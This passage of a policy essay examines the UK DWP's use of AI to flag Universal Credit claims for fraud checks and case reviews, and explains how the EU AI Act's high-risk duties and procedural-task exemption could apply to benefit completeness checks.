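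Outside scrutiny has focused mainly on discrimination. In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, decided to take no further action on the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that confidential information from DWP satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This doesn't explain the disparity in the referral figures, because a model can refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often without using nationality, for example if it uses the length of address histories and new arrivals have shorter ones.

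Meanwhile, DWP is moving AI into a much larger program, Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already on Universal Credit are getting the right amount. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect these reviews to reach millions of claimants in the coming years. IBTimes UK reported on November 19, 2026, in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, that DWP was testing a model to choose which claims to review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

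The month before, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had proved correct, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which was that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation." The reply included no rates. It is compatible with the new test, because a case review isn't a fraud investigation and an employee makes the decision. However, a claimant who has to prove a claim again does the same work in a case review as in a fraud investigation.

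The fairness assessment for advances can't show how the new model will affect people, because it covers a different decision about different claimants. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. Interviews like these are a good way to learn how a review burdens someone, but not how often it burdens people whose claims were correct. DWP could measure that by recording hours, delays and lost payments for everyone the model selects and for a random group it doesn't select.

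### Whether EU law requires such a test

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check a few months before the EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. The act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Benefits for food, housing or care fit this description, but building permits don't clearly fit it.

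The developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, check its data for bias, and consider how the system could affect vulnerable groups. The act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before a public office first uses such a system, it must assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them.

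These duties overlap with the six steps, but they don't explicitly require an audit of refusals or interviews with people who dropped out. An office could probably meet these duties with good figures on accuracy and bias and still not know how many eligible people gave up because of its letters.

Some completeness checks may be exempt even from these duties. The act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Such tasks include sorting incoming documents into categories and turning unstructured information into structured data. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their economic situation or behavior.

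A program that only splits Boyd's upload into documents and labels them for a caseworker fits the exemption well. A risk score like Smart Check's almost certainly doesn't, because it profiles applicants. Many products fall in between. The German tool forml, for example, checks income limits as well as completeness, according to BMDS. Comparing someone's income with a limit is part of evaluating eligibility.

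The hardest case is a program that finds a gap in an application and automatically sends the applicant a letter with a deadline. Its task is narrow and procedural, but if Boyd doesn't answer, the letter leads to a refusal, so the program seems to have materially influenced the outcome. The developer first judges whether the exemption applies and must document the reasons, so it has an incentive to describe the program as a simple sorting tool. Dutch practice is more cautious in at least one case. The Dutch Algorithm Register uses the label "impactful" for a tool that helps determine eligibility by checking, for example, whether an applicant has filled in the required fields.

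The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits. Public authorities with systems already in use by then have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design sooner.
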